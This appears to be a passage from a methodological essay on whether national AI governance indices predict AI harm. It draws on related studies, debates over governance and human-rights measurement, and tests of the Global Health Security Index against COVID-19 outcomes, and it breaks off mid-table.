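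A null result from 40 countries is weak evidence that an index has no predictive value. If the measured correlation were exactly zero, the true one could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.31 to 0.31. This would rule out a very strong predictor, but the index could still be moderately useful, useless or mildly misleading.

Errors in the harm data also make a correlation harder to detect. If recorded harm has a correlation of 0.7 with actual harm and the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.30, and the 40-country test would have less than 80% power to detect it.

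Small samples also inflate the correlations that reach statistical significance. With 24 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true value. Someone who reads only the published successes would greatly overestimate how well the index predicts outcomes.

The incremental test needs even more data. Detecting the three-and-a-half-point gain over income in the earlier example would take about 165 countries, more than the responsible-AI index covers. Adding years of data adds many rows but much less new information, because a country's laws and institutions change slowly and its 2027 score will resemble its 2026 score.

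### Laws that follow harm

Governments often regulate because something has gone wrong, so a helpful law can look harmful if the test treats the earlier harm as the law's effect. A larger sample would not correct this error.

Suppose one country, Arden, has 200 wrongful arrests a year and another, Belmar, has 100. Arden passes a law that cuts wrongful arrests by 30%, to 140, while Belmar stays at 100. Arden now has a higher governance score than Belmar but also 40% more wrongful arrests, even though its law prevents 60 a year.

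The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of harm that came before a governance measure. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) recounts that the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and that the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice. The Netherlands later set up the public register of algorithms that now earns it credit in the responsible-AI index. A study that matched the country's current score with harm over the past decade would link good disclosure to one of Europe's worst cases of algorithmic harm.

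Using an earlier score does not fully solve this. Arden's law comes before next year's arrests but after the arrests that prompted it, and a country with a serious problem this year is likely to have one next year too.

Comparing changes in harm is better than comparing levels. Arden's wrongful arrests fell by 60, from 200 to 140, while Belmar's did not fall. But this comparison can overstate the law's benefit if Arden passed it after an unusually bad year. If Arden normally has 150 wrongful arrests, the number would probably have dropped to about 150 anyway, and the law prevented only about 10. Researchers need several years of data from before the law and a comparison country where harm was following a similar trend.

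### The closest existing studies

Eleven searches in late 2026 found no study that tests a published AI governance index against AI harm recorded afterwards. Four of the searches were of the main preprint server for computer science and seven were of the open web. They did not cover medical databases or news archives, or go far into research on individual AI laws, so such a study may exist. Two studies come fairly close.

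*AI literacy for safe deployment* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) compared OECD counts of incidents and hazards in 62 countries from 2014 to 2024 with two sub-scores from Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. It used the talent sub-score to represent AI literacy and the operating-environment sub-score to represent institutions and regulation. The comparison used a negative binomial model, which is designed for counts that vary widely.

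Countries with more AI talent had more recorded incidents, which Park and colleagues attribute to greater exposure and better detection. The link was weaker in countries with a more mature operating environment. One would expect this pattern if regulation makes skilled people use AI more safely.

The result is encouraging for AI governance but does not test prediction. Tortoise Media first published its index in 2019, so no published score existed before the incidents of 2014 to 2018. The outcome measure also includes hazards and depends on news coverage. Countries with mature institutions might have fewer incidents, or they might deal with more of them before journalists find out.

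Niu argues for the second possibility, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu uses the previous year's Online Service Index, a United Nations measure of how far governments have put their services online, to predict an outcome taken from the AI Incident Database.

| Outcome | Link with the Online Service Index |
|---|---|
| Whether the database has any incident for that country and year | A score 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes with a chance about 10 percentage points lower |
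| Incidents per million people | No clear link |

The first result is statistically weak, but a second method, which uses only the six countries whose records varied, gives a result in the same direction. Niu interprets the pattern as "not necessarily a safer system, but a quieter one", in which digital administrations absorb failures before the public sees them. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that these countries are safer.

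Ten countries are too few to choose between the two. Niu says the second result covers only cases where an incident occurred, but it uses the same 80 combinations of country and year as the first. The United Nations publishes the Online Service Index only every two years, so an annual analysis has to fill in the years between. The index also covers digital government in general. Niu's appendix does include Oxford Insights' AI index, but as the variable to be explained rather than as a predictor of incidents.

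*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects OECD incidents to 2030 in three scenarios. Incidents reach about 1,000 a month in the middle scenario and decline after 2025 in the best one, which has strong oversight. The projections use exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its own past values and cannot estimate the effect of regulation. The paper therefore assumes the benefit of oversight in the best scenario rather than testing it.

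*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checks incidents from 2020 to 2026 against rules such as the EU's AI Act. This can show which duties companies seem to neglect when things go wrong. But every case in the sample is a failure, so it can't show whether companies that follow the rules have fewer failures.

### Trust, adoption and good government

Some studies test national scores against outcomes that are easier to measure than harm. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys from 47 countries and found that people in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. Their predictor is a democracy index, but the responsible-AI index includes measures of democracy and the rule of law, so countries that score high on it may well have publics that are warier of AI.

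People in democracies may trust AI less because they hear more about its failures, rather than because AI is more dangerous there. The AGILE Index counts public trust in AI towards "governance effectiveness", so a country could score higher because its citizens never learn about AI failures.

*Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?* compares Oxford Insights' readiness scores with a separate index of good government in 97 countries from 2021 to 2024. It uses *fixed effects*, which compare each country with itself in other years and so remove lasting differences between countries, such as long-standing wealth. Researchers could use the same design with AI harm as the outcome. But it would work poorly over a period as short as four years, because real readiness changes slowly and some of the movement in the scores comes from changes in Oxford Insights' method.

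Evidence about AI use should be treated separately from evidence about safety. A readiness index works as intended if it forecasts how quickly hospitals and ministries adopt AI, even if higher scores also predict more incidents because wider use creates more opportunities for them.

A third question is how often AI causes harm when people use it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, built one index of AI use and another of incidents and found that use is rising substantially faster. That suggests recorded incidents per unit of use are falling, which is mildly good news. But the incident index mixes actual harm with thwarted misuse and lawsuits, and the usage index mostly reflects consumer products. The comparison also provides no evidence that any country's laws caused the fall.

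### One badly graded European company

Company grades are a limited test of whether strict regulation produces safer AI developers. For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The French company Mistral came last. The Institute calls this "European dissonance", because the EU is a leader in AI safety regulation. France also does well in the responsible-AI index.

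If the grades are right, Mistral is a counterexample to the claim that every company based in a strictly regulated country has good safety practices. Its grade cannot show that EU regulation has no effect, because nobody knows how Mistral would have behaved without that regulation, and the index includes no other EU company.

The AI Act also had little time to affect the grades. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, ten months before the Institute stopped collecting evidence, and the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Institute notes that four American companies and Google DeepMind published fuller safety frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached, so some of the Act's benefits may appear in their grades instead of Mistral's.

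Differences within countries are a bigger problem for national scores. Anthropic came first and xAI received a failing grade, although both are American. DeepSeek failed, while two other Chinese companies did not. A national score is the same for every company in a country, so it cannot explain these differences. Nine companies from a few countries therefore provide much less evidence about national governance than nine countries would.

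The grades also measure companies' practices rather than the harm they cause. A careless company whose models are less capable or less popular may cause less damage than a careful one with hundreds of millions of users. The grades would not be an independent outcome for testing the *Global Index for AI Safety* either, because that index already includes the Institute's 2024 grades, and Yi Zeng, who led it, is one of the seven experts on the 2026 panel.

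### A possible source of test data

The Global AI Indicator Database could save researchers much of the work of setting up a proper test. Its first version has more than 2.3 million values for 214 countries from 1998 to 2025, and anyone can download it from Harvard's data archive. It combines data from Stanford's AI Index, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the OECD's AI observatory. A planned second version would add eight sources, including the World Bank, whose income figures could serve as the baseline.

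A test would still include far fewer than 214 countries, because the responsible-AI index covers only 135. The database also holds about 10,700 values per country on average, so some will match almost any record of harm by chance. A researcher should therefore choose the score, outcome and baseline before downloading any data.

The database's creator also plans to use it to build national indices of AI safety and existential risk, including an "Alignment Preparedness Index". Testing one of these indices against an outcome from the same database would risk contamination, because the score and the outcome would share a source.

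Researchers should also keep each score as it was first published. A test that used only Oxford Insights' corrected readiness scores from January 2026 would rely on information that was not publicly available to a forecaster in December 2025.

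## What rule-of-law and human-rights indices show about validation

Political scientists have argued for more than 25 years about whether national scores for governance and human rights measure what their names suggest. Some AI indices include these scores, so they have the same problems. Unlike AI researchers, human-rights researchers have decades of yearly records of abuse in most countries, so they can test which facts about a country help predict how badly its government treats people.

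### How three long-running indices produce their scores

The World Bank compiles the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) from existing data. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Bank combines more than 400 indicators from 35 sources into six scores: Rule of Law, Control of Corruption, Government Effectiveness, Regulatory Quality, Political Stability, and Voice and Accountability. Twenty-one sources are expert ratings, thirteen are surveys of households or firms, and one uses both. All of them record perceptions. The Rule of Law score reflects how well experts, managers and residents think the courts and police perform, so a new law changes the score only if it changes their opinions.

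The team first puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages each source's answers on a dimension, so a source gains no influence by asking more questions. It then treats every source as a noisy reading of the true level of governance and gives more weight to sources with smaller errors. The weight of source $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the source's errors, on a scale where governance itself has a variance of 1 between countries. Suppose three sources put Arden 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 units above the world average, and their error variances are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the estimate is

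$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.125 \times 0.4 = 0.85$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which pulls the estimate slightly towards the world average to allow for error in all three sources. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$, so if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that Arden's true level lies between 0.27 and 1.43.

Publishing these margins of error makes it harder to read too much into the scores. In 2024 the team could tell just over 60% of country pairs apart. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of scores rose by a clear margin, and about 6% fell by a clear margin. AI scores may well change faster, because a government can pass its first AI law in a single session of parliament. Even so, a rise of a few places in one year means little without a margin of error.

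The margins of error are too narrow if sources share mistakes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but experts often read the same reports. Suppose two sources have an error variance of 0.25 each. If their errors are independent, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.33$. If both repeat the same mistake, the second source adds nothing and the standard error should be $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The method also gives such sources more weight, because it estimates a source's error variance from how closely it agrees with the others. Jiang and colleagues leave out expert ratings that openly draw on existing datasets, but they accept that some experts' judgements may still overlap.

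Until December 2025, the Bank fixed the world average at zero every year, so the scores could not show whether governance was improving worldwide. Its new method lets the average change and adds a scale from 0 to 100. The ends of the scale are two hypothetical countries, one with the best possible answer in every worldwide source and one with the worst. The Bank also recalculated all the scores back to 1996. Publishers of AI indices could likewise recalculate their old scores when they change their rules, as long as they have kept the old evidence.

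The revision also removed 27 political indicators, on subjects such as freedom of assembly, because the team found too little evidence linking them to economic development or thought them too vague or outside a government's control. The removal hardly changed the two scores involved, whose old and new versions correlate at 0.99. However, the team kept some indicators because published research linked them to growth, which complicates any later test against economic growth.

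The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index bases its scores on surveys of two groups. Ordinary residents describe their own dealings with officials and the police, while lawyers and other specialists give their opinions on matters few residents could assess, such as how commercial courts handle disputes.

V-Dem relies mainly on country specialists, several of whom rate the same country and year. They choose from levels described in words, for example when rating how often a government obeys its high court, and one expert's "seldom" may be another's "about half the time". To correct for this, V-Dem also asks experts to rate hypothetical cases, and a statistical model uses the answers to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. An AI index could use this method only if several people scored each country independently.

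The Global Index on Responsible AI draws on the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), the World Justice Project and V-Dem. The WGI already use the other two as sources, so the responsible-AI index can count some judgements twice. Jiang and colleagues exclude compilations such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, partly because they want original data.

### Whether six indicators measure six things

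Early critics of the WGI complained mostly about bias and poor comparability. Thomas (2010), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, questioned something more basic, their *construct validity*, or whether they measure the concepts they are named after. An indicator can give consistent results without doing so. If the Rule of Law score actually measured something else, such as how comfortable foreign investors feel, policymakers would be relying on the wrong data rather than on imprecise data.

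Thomas called the Worldwide Governance Indicators an "elaborate and unsupported hypothesis". Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009) argue in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"* that construct validity is not a useful way to judge the indicators, and that Thomas gives no evidence that failing such a test has practical consequences.

The second argument is somewhat persuasive for forecasting. A score that reliably predicted which countries would have more wrongful arrests would be useful even if nobody could say exactly what it measured. The argument is much weaker when a minister reads a low Rule of Law score and decides to reform the courts. It also leaves critics to prove that the name is wrong, when the publisher chose the name and should be able to defend it.

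In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010), Langbein and Knack tested whether the six indicators measure distinct things. They used factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among several measures, and modeled how the six might cause one another. They found that the indicators appear to measure "the same broad concept".

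In a 2010 reply, Kaufmann and colleagues begin by distinguishing correlation from causation. People with degrees earn more, perhaps because university teaches useful skills or perhaps because the clever people who get in would have earned more anyway. Either way, a degree and a salary are different things. Similarly, honest courts may reduce corruption, so scores for Rule of Law and Control of Corruption could rise together even if each measured its own subject perfectly.

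Many of the sources behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) feed several of the six scores, and since 2025 one indicator can count towards two of them. Jiang and colleagues accept that these shared inputs produce some of the correlation between the scores, and they give this as a reason for not combining the six into one total. Most publishers of AI indices do produce a total, although the pillars of these indices can share sources too.

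Correlated scores are hard to tell apart in a test even if they measure different things. Suppose researchers want to know whether the rule of law or control of corruption does more to prevent AI harm, and the two scores correlate at 0.9. The variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 5.3$$

compared with two unrelated scores. A comparison that would have needed 100 countries now needs about 530, and the world has only about 200.

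This problem affects AI indices where they use these scores as background conditions, but it affects their AI-specific parts less. The WGI barely change when the team drops any one source (correlations with the full version are 0.96 or higher) or weights all sources equally. AI indices tend to have the opposite problem, and Levy Yeyati reports an average correlation of 0.33.

Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning compared measures of the rule of law in *On the Limited Interchangeability of Rule of Law Measures* (2011) and concluded that researchers cannot freely swap one for another. Differences can arise from what each measure includes. The WGI's Rule of Law score, for example, covers contracts, property rights, police and courts, but also the likelihood of crime and violence. A country with safe streets and judges who obey the president could do better on it than on a measure limited to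 judicial independence.

A researcher who finds that "the rule of law" predicts low AI harm should therefore repeat the test with a second measure. This is even more important for "AI governance", which lacks the long legal tradition that helps define the rule of law. The safety index and the responsible-AI index rank 35 countries in almost unrelated orders.

### Law on paper and what people experience

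Jiang and colleagues argue for using perceptions partly because statutes don't show whether officials will apply the rules fairly, which matters to a business deciding whether to invest, and because corruption often leaves no documents to count. They also think perceptions are harder to manipulate, because a government can change a law that an index tracks more easily than it can change what thousands of residents have seen. But they acknowledge that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence people's answers.

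*Sham Constitutions* (2013), by David Law and Mila Versteeg, compares the rights in national constitutions with measures of whether governments respect them. It examines how often governments violate rights their own constitutions guarantee, for example by torturing prisoners when the constitution forbids torture. The size of this gap between law and practice does not measure harm, because a government could close it by removing the ban on torture and continuing to torture prisoners. For the same reason, an AI index that scored only the gap between rules and practice would favour countries with few rules.

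In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett found a similar gap in business regulation by comparing two World Bank datasets. For Doing Business, experts estimated how long official procedures should take under the law. For the Enterprise Surveys, managers reported how long the procedures had taken their own firms. On the three broadly similar measures they compared, the official times were a poor summary of what firms experienced. The Bank later ended Doing Business after a scandal over its data.

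They explain this with a distinction between rules and deals. Suppose the steps that Belmar's law requires for a building permit should take 200 days. A firm with a friend in the ministry gets its permit in 15 days, a firm that pays an official gets it in 40, and a firm that does neither is still waiting after a year. None of these waits matches the legal figure. If Belmar cuts the legal requirement to 100 days, its score for the law as written improves, but the first two firms notice no change and the third may still be waiting.

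AI rules could work the same way. A law that requires agencies to assess their algorithms might lead to careful checks at one ministry, a copied form at a second and an exemption at a third, yet all three would count the same in an index that records the law. Researchers have no worldwide survey of agencies or firms about what AI rules change in practice, so they cannot yet repeat the comparison. The job is easier for the most capable models than it was for building permits, because only a few companies make those models and researchers can examine each one.

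Research on civil society compares law and practice as predictors more directly. Suparna Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss asked whether crackdowns on non-governmental organisations (NGOs) predict worse human rights abuse. *Online appendix for "NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses"* (Chaudhry and Heiss, 2021) sets out their statistical models. They found that restrictive laws alone added little to predictions of later repression, but that governments' treatment of civil society in practice did improve them. This is a reason to test enforcement records separately from laws in an AI index. AI laws may still be informative, because a law that restricts face recognition has a quite different purpose from one that restricts NGOs.

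### When better monitoring makes the record look worse

Records of practice also have a weakness, because the people who keep them change over time. As campaigners and officials gather more information about abuse, abuse can appear to be increasing even if governments are behaving no worse than before. Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink called this the "human rights information paradox" in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2013).

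Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, builds on that argument. The standard datasets, which researchers code from yearly reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, showed almost no overall change in 35 years. Fariss thinks the monitors became stricter in three ways:

- They looked harder for abuse, and their information improved.
- They looked in more places, with help from a growing number of local groups.
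- They classified more acts as abuse. In 1999, for example, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that it might in future treat as torture acts that it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

The State Department's reports on Guatemala show how much more material coders had to work with:

| Report | Words on torture | Words in the whole report | Torture rating |
|---|---|---|---|
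| 1981 | 329 | 3,930 | Frequent |
| 1991 | 562 | 5,768 | Some |
| 2001 | 3,669 | 32,064 | Frequent |

The rating worsened between 1991 and 2001, but the section on torture also became more than six times as long. The table alone cannot show whether police tortured more people or the State Department learned more about it. Early reports also missed some abuses. Amnesty International initially focused on political prisoners and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had often carried them out during the 1960s and early 1970s.

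To separate conduct from reporting, Fariss uses a *latent variable* model, which estimates something nobody can observe directly from several things that people can. It works as follows:

1. Each country has a true but unobserved level of respect for human rights in each year. The rights concerned are those that protect people from political imprisonment, torture, disappearance and killing by the state.
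2. Thirteen published measures give imperfect evidence of that level. Eight come from the yearly reports, and five record whether extreme events such as genocide or mass killing took place.
3. Each measure has thresholds. A country whose true level falls below the lowest threshold for torture, for instance, will probably get a rating of "frequent".
4. The estimate for each year starts from the same country's level in the previous year, because conduct usually changes slowly.
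5. The thresholds for the eight report-based measures can shift from year to year. The thresholds for the five measures of extreme events stay fixed, which gives the model an anchor.
6. Fariss compares the results with those of a second model in which no thresholds can move.

A small calculation shows what a shifting threshold does. In a simplified version of the model, the chance of a "frequent torture" rating is

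$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{threshold} - \text{respect})}}$$

Suppose Arden's level of respect is 0 in 1985 and the threshold is −1, so its chance of the worst rating is 27%. By 2005 its level has improved to 1, but stricter monitoring has raised the threshold to 1 as well. Its chance of the worst rating is now 50%, even though it treats people better than it did in 1985.

Average respect for human rights stays roughly flat if the thresholds are fixed, but if they are allowed to move, it declines until the late 1970s and then improves. The moving-threshold model also fits the data much better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It scores 53,706 on the measure of fit that Fariss uses, compared with 55,027 for the fixed-threshold model. Lower is better on this measure, and a difference of ten is substantial.

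The thresholds for political imprisonment did not shift over time. Fariss finds this reassuring, because political prisoners were Amnesty International's original focus and its standard for them should have changed least.

The correction also reversed a finding about treaty ratification. Earlier studies found that countries that ratified the United Nations Convention Against Torture were more likely to commit abuses than those that did not. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, attributes this to rising monitoring standards, which hid real improvements. Monitors became stricter as more countries ratified, so ratification can appear to go with abuse even if it does no harm. A study of AI laws could easily make the same mistake, because the numbers of laws and recorded incidents are both rising.

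The main criticism concerns the anchor. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replaced all the data on lesser violations, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every measure could have a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared.

Their result follows from the fifth step. If the thresholds for torture ratings can move every year, the model can attribute any worldwide rise in those ratings to stricter monitors. The ratings then barely affect the estimated worldwide trend, which has to come from the measures of genocide and mass killing. Governments may well commit fewer massacres now but torture as many prisoners as before, and the model would be poor at distinguishing this from a decline in both.

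Defenders of the moving-threshold model reply that the critics have misunderstood where standards change. They say the change happens when monitors write their reports, not when academics later turn the reports into numbers. If so, treating the ratings as comparable across decades builds in the error the model is meant to correct. They also cite simulations that support the finding of improvement.

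Fariss has a good argument for using extreme events as the anchor. Mass killings are harder to hide than torture, and researchers revise the event records when new evidence emerges, whereas nobody corrects a report from 1981. The anchor is not fully independent, though, because two of the five event datasets use Amnesty International's reports as a secondary source. If monitors have also become better at detecting mass killings, the true improvement would be larger than Fariss estimates. A harder problem is that the statistics cannot show whether trends in mass killing are a good guide to trends in ordinary police brutality.

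The problem of changing standards clearly applies to AI incidents, whose definitions and search methods have already changed within a few years. Fariss's solution is harder to apply. AI has no long series of extreme events to serve as an anchor, and a worldwide count of zero catastrophes every year would not help to estimate a threshold. Deaths that a court or an accident investigator has attributed to AI might eventually serve. Fariss also had only two main explanations to separate, whereas the number of AI systems in use is growing quickly, so a rise in incidents could come from more AI, worse AI or better reporting.

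### Testing which facts predict repression

*An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (Hill and Jones, 2014) comes closest to the test that AI indices need. It measured how much each possible cause of repression, such as trade or treaty membership, improved predictions of which governments were more abusive. Hill and Jones used cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for statistically significant correlations between these factors and repression.

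Measuring prediction error is a more demanding test than checking statistical significance, because with thousands of observations a factor can be significant and still hardly change any prediction. *Enhancing Validity in Observational Settings When Replication is Not Possible* (2017) gives another reason to measure it. Political scientists can rerun a calculation but not the history that produced the data, so performance on unseen cases is some of the best evidence they can get.

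In *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice* (2014), Hill and Jones describe two methods. The first starts with a model that uses only a country's income per person and population. They then add other factors to see whether the predictions improve, which is a test of incremental validity.

The second uses *random forests*, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It can pick up patterns that a simple regression misses, such as a factor that matters only in poor countries. After fitting the model, Hill and Jones shuffled the values of one factor at random between observations and measured how much accuracy fell. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 unseen cases. If scrambling the data on judicial independence reduces this to 73, the model was getting seven correct answers from that factor. If scrambling the data on treaties leaves the figure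 at 80, the model did not need to know about treaties. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

Many of the supposed causes of repression did not improve the predictions. The ones that did well were a mixture of legal, economic and international factors:

| Type of factor | What predicted repression well | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Law and courts | Judicial independence; a constitutional right to a fair trial; a common-law legal system | A government cannot easily change its legal tradition |
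| Economy and population | State revenue from natural resources; a large share of young people; openness to trade | These may stand in for other differences between countries |
| International groups | The presence of international NGOs | NGOs may also help monitors to find abuse |
| Politics and conflict | Democracy; civil war | Their definitions overlap with repression |
| Factors added later | Economic sanctions; an economy that runs on contracts; a second measure of judicial independence | Sanctions may be a response to abuse |

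Domestic factors generally helped more than international ones. The factors in the last row come from a second analysis, which Hill and Jones ran after realising that they had left out several candidates. Some of these factors did better than every factor in the published article. The ranking therefore depends on which candidates the researchers include, and a test of AI indices would have the same limitation. For example, if the test left out the amount of AI in use, a governance score might seem to predict outcomes better than it does because it is correlated with that amount.

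The results for courts give some reason to think that indices measuring institutions can be useful predictors. The fair-trial result suggests that written law can be informative too, since a constitution's text helped to predict what governments did. This may be true of only some written rules, so it makes sense to test an AI index's legal indicators one at a time. For example, a right to challenge an automated decision could be tested separately from a general statement of AI principles.

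Hill and Jones treat their two strongest predictors, democracy and civil war, with caution because part of the prediction is true by definition. A government that imprisons or kills large numbers of opponents soon stops counting as a democracy, and researchers classify a conflict as a civil war partly by its death toll, which probably includes many civilians. A study that used the WGI to predict the Political Terror Scale would have a similar problem, because the scale is one of the WGI's 35 sources. Coders derive this rating of state violence from the same Amnesty International and State Department reports.

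Their advice about sanctions is less convincing. They write that because governments choose whether to impose sanctions, the result has a "straightforward policy implication". But governments often impose sanctions in response to abuse, so sanctions could predict repression well without affecting it. Even if sanctions do affect it, the gain in accuracy does not show whether they reduce repression or make it worse.

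Hill and Jones also say that their analysis "cannot properly be called forecasting". Cross-validation tests a model on cases that were left out when it was fitted, but the model may still be fitted to later years and tested on earlier ones. Political scientists who forecast coups and state failure have gone further and predicted events before they happened.

Researchers could use much the same design for AI, starting with a simple baseline and adding the rule of law, AI laws and evidence of enforcement one at a time. If adding the rule of law improved predictions and adding AI laws did not improve them further, a forecaster could use the World Justice Project's index and ignore the AI ranking.

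There is much less data on AI incidents, however. Fariss's estimates cover 9,267 combinations of country and year from 1949 to 2010, while Niu's study of AI incidents had 80. Repression is also common enough to vary between countries every year, whereas many countries have few or no recorded AI incidents.

Governments also have less control over many AI harms than over abuses by their own officials. The state that employs the police also runs the courts that could stop them from torturing prisoners, so it makes sense that independent judges predict less torture. Argentine courts have much less control over how an American company builds its chatbot. Governance scores should therefore predict harm best where a government uses the AI itself, as in policing and welfare, and rather poorly where a failure inside a foreign developer causes the harm.

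## Preparedness scores that were later tested by events

Governments violate human rights every year, so researchers can test a governance score against thousands of cases. Emergency preparedness scores are harder to test because the emergency may not come for decades. The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) is an exception because its first edition came out in October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China.

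### The best-prepared countries of 2019

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then scored each country from 0 to 100. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers general conditions such as political stability, government effectiveness and infrastructure.

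The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the index's report concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States led four of the six categories but came 19th for risk environment.

Seven months later, the ranking looked badly wrong in places. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, collected these early figures:

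| Country | GHS rank | GHS score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 52 | 47.9 | 5 |

Australia and South Korea did about as well as their scores suggested. But Slovakia, in 52nd place, had one-hundredth of Britain's reported death rate.

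### Early tests that pointed the wrong way

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 OECD members on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of cases that had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The correlation with the GHS ranking was −0.41, so countries ranked as better prepared tended to do worse. They did not adjust for age, income or when the virus arrived.

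Some of the data were clearly faulty. New Zealand had a recovery rate of 124%, while the rates for the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain were below 0.5%, presumably because of how those countries recorded recoveries. But these faults do not explain the result, because ranking the countries by deaths alone also gives a negative correlation, of −0.40.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested the scores against two outcomes. The first was how quickly 26 countries outside China detected their first case, up to 20 February 2020. Countries with higher scores were somewhat faster (a correlation of −0.32 with the number of days), but the index added little once the comparison included the risk of importing the virus, which the team estimated from air travel out of four Chinese cities. The virus's earlier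 arrival was the main reason some countries detected it sooner. Importation risk alone accounted for 63% of the variation in detection times without Nepal, an outlier, and 33% with it.

The second outcome, reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, had a correlation of 0.31 with the index, again in the wrong direction. After Haider and colleagues adjusted for age and other differences between countries, an extra index point went with about 1% more deaths, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over went with about 10% more deaths.

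Haider and colleagues got similar results for the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary assessment of health security that countries carry out with the WHO. The GHS Index and the JEE had a correlation of 0.82, yet neither predicted deaths. The two measures therefore had convergent validity without predictive validity, at least for the outcome they used.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, made a more careful attempt in The Lancet. They covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and used estimates of true infections and deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) instead of official counts. They also split the outcome in two:

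- For infections per person, they adjusted for season, altitude, population density, income and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses.
- For the infection-fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die, they adjusted for age, income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other factors.

Neither the GHS Index nor the JEE had a meaningful link with either outcome, nor did their separate components. By contrast, people's trust in one another accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4%. If those links were causal, raising trust in every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut global infections by about 40% for trust in one another and 13% for trust in government.

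The trust result calls for some caution because the surveys date from 2017 to 2021. Some people answered after the pandemic had begun and may have trusted their government because it had handled the pandemic well. Trust was also unrelated to the infection-fatality ratio, and about 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

### Deaths that nobody counted

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor way to compare countries that differ in their ability to count them. *Excess deaths* are deaths from any cause minus the number expected in normal times. They avoid part of the problem because they don't require anyone to diagnose COVID-19.

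Age is the other problem, because rich countries tend to have both higher scores and older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmar, each have 10 million people, and 20% of people in Arden are 65 or over, compared with 4% in Belmar. In a reference country, the virus killed 15 in every 1,000 people aged 65 or over and 0.5 in every 1,000 younger people.

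| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 25,000 | 1,620 |
| Excess deaths | 27,200 | 16,200 |
| Deaths expected at the reference country's rates | 34,000 | 10,800 |
| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Arden seems to have done about 15 times worse than Belmar on reported deaths. The gap is smaller for excess deaths, because Belmar recorded only a tenth of its death toll. Adjusting for age as well reverses the comparison, because Arden lost fewer people than its age structure would suggest and Belmar lost more.

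Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied this method to 183 countries, with the United States as the reference. Their outcome was the ratio in the last row of the table, using IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021:

| Outcome | Link with the GHS Index |
|---|---|
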